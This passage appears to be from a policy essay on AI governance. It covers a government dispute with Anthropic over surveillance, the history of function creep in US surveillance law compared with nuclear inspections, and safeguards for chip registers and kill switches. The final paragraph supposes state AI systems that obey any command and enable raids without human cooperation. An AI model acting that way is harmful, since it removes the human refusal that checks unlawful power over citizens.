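The Anthropic dispute gives critics of safety policy plenty of support. Officials used a law about sabotage against a company that had said no to surveillance, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act as well, which was passed in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. A government willing to stretch those laws would probably stretch an AI licensing law too, and with less effort.

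But the government did all this without any AI safety law, so refusing to pass one would not have protected Anthropic. The dispute also supports people who fear unregulated AI. A few executives' terms of service restricted one way the government could use AI to watch Americans, and voters had chosen neither the executives nor the terms. The restriction was also weak. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Patel expects that within a year of any company's refusal, someone else will offer an equally good model. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the government whichever supplier it chose.

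People designing chip controls have reason to heed the department's fear of depending on a hostile supplier, because foreign buyers could share it. American officials considered it intolerable that a San Francisco company might disable a model during a war, even though it had no technical way to do so once the model was deployed. India or Brazil would have at least as good a reason to reject chips that Washington actually could switch off.

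### How powers spread, and why inspections mostly didn't

American surveillance after September 2001 is one of the best-documented examples of function creep. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court for business records in terrorism investigations, and Congress later required that the records be relevant to such an investigation. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency used this provision to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, on the theory that all of them were relevant because some might be useful later. The court approved the collection after hearing only the government's side. Most of the public learned about it in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the details.

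In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

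Another part of the Patriot Act let investigators search a property and tell the owner later. Its supporters talked mostly about using these searches against terrorists, but the law allowed them for any federal crime. In the 2013 fiscal year, federal courts recorded about 11,000 requests for such searches, of which more than 9,000 concerned drugs and 51 concerned terrorism.

Officials also ignored limits that did exist. Section 702 of the foreign surveillance law lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, and the FBI may search the results under certain rules. In an opinion released in 2023, the surveillance court described about 278,000 FBI searches that broke those rules, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

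Nuclear inspections have a much better record. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, limits inspections to the "exclusive purpose" of checking that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also requires the agency to protect commercial secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites that inspectors weren't visiting. The agency then sought wider access, and its members approved a model agreement for this in 1997. Each country has to accept it separately, and some never have. The inspectors' powers grew openly, for the original purpose, and only where governments agreed.

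Another group of inspectors was used for more than its stated purpose. The United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, and it relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by national governments. In early 1999 American officials admitted to newspapers that their intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Security Council replaced the commission later that year.

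Part of the difference lies in what officials collected and from whom. Uranium measurements are of little use to anyone who wants to harass a journalist, while telephone records show whom the journalist called. A government knows when inspectors arrive, employs lawyers and can refuse to go beyond the agreement. Americans didn't know the NSA was taking their telephone records, so they could hardly object. The surveillance agencies could also widen their own powers by secretly reinterpreting a word, whereas the nuclear inspectors had to ask for more authority. UNSCOM also had a narrow task, but the governments that lent it staff had their own uses for what those people could learn.

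By these standards, a law that makes large developers report their training runs looks more like a nuclear inspection than like Section 215. The companies know what they hand over, can afford to fight in court, and reveal little about anyone else. A central store of cloud customers' records would be closer to the telephone programme, especially if officials could search it without telling the customers. The Chip Security Act's possible register of foreign chip users falls somewhere between them. Private measures can also expand, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence did when it went from optional to compulsory for foreign cloud companies in about a year.

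MIRI's treaty proposal cites nuclear inspections as a precedent, but the role it gives to American and Chinese spies makes it more like UNSCOM than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Safeguards and what they can stop

Scher and colleagues name three safeguards for the domestic powers in their plan: control by several countries, narrow legal authority and transparency, but they say little about how these would work. The other common suggestions are expiry dates and court review. Each of the five safeguards would stop a different kind of abuse.

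| Safeguard | Abuse it could stop | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow purpose in the statute | Using a register of chips to investigate tax evasion or a newspaper's sources | Interpret the words broadly, preferably in secret |
| An expiry date | Keeping an emergency power because nobody bothers to repeal it | Win renewal after a frightening event |
| Review by courts | Punishing a company for criticism or shutting it down without evidence | Act first, or use a second law |
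| Control shared by rival states | One government disabling another's chips | Strike a deal with the rival, or use national powers at home |
| Published audits | Hidden searches and gradual growth in the data collected | Classify the findings or dismiss the auditors |

A narrow purpose helps most when the statute also forbids other uses. The delayed-notice searches show the risk of lawmakers merely assuming that officials will concentrate on terrorists. For chips, a statute could bar prosecutors from using the register as evidence in unrelated cases and bar agencies from combining it with other databases. An official who wanted to do either would then have to ask Congress in public.

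Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress renewed Section 215 repeatedly, including in 2011, while most of the public still didn't know how the NSA was using it. But the section lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a new version. An expiry date means lawmakers must act to keep a power rather than to end it, which is an advantage when they are divided. It's much less useful if they don't know what they are renewing, so it needs to be combined with published audits.

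The Anthropic case shows how slowly courts can work when a government invokes national security. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after Trump's order. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company whose chips the government had switched off. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once", because either law alone was enough to cause trouble for Anthropic's customers. A statute creating a chip authority could reduce this problem by requiring a hearing before any shutdown, except in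 a short emergency, and by making that procedure the only legal way to order one.

Shared control between rivals would protect the governments that share it but not their dissidents, because neither government has much reason to defend the other's citizens. Protecting dissidents would require giving a vote to someone independent of their own government, such as a domestic court.

Auditors need protection too. The oversight board that examined the telephone programme lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed three of its members. It would be harder to silence several auditors at once if they had separate employers and the legislature appointed some of them.

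None of this would restrain a government that disobeyed the law. Its options would depend mostly on which controls earlier governments had built. It would learn little from training reports, which would name a few companies it already knew, but it could use a chip register to find buildings to raid. Raiding them would still take police, technicians and electricity workers, any of whom might refuse, as the guards in Berlin did. If the government had a remote kill switch, a few people with a signing key could disable an opponent's computers. Lawmakers who worry about their successors should therefore prefer controls that need many people's cooperation, such as physical inspections, even though these are slower and more expensive.

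That protection would last only as long as the police and technicians were people. If they were replaced by AI systems that obeyed whoever commanded them, a lawless government could carry out the raids without human cooperation, whether or not the chips had a kill switch. Rules on which orders the state's own AI systems must refuse would then matter more than rules on chips. In the Anthropic dispute, the American government insisted that a supplier should not set such limits, and Congress had not set them either.
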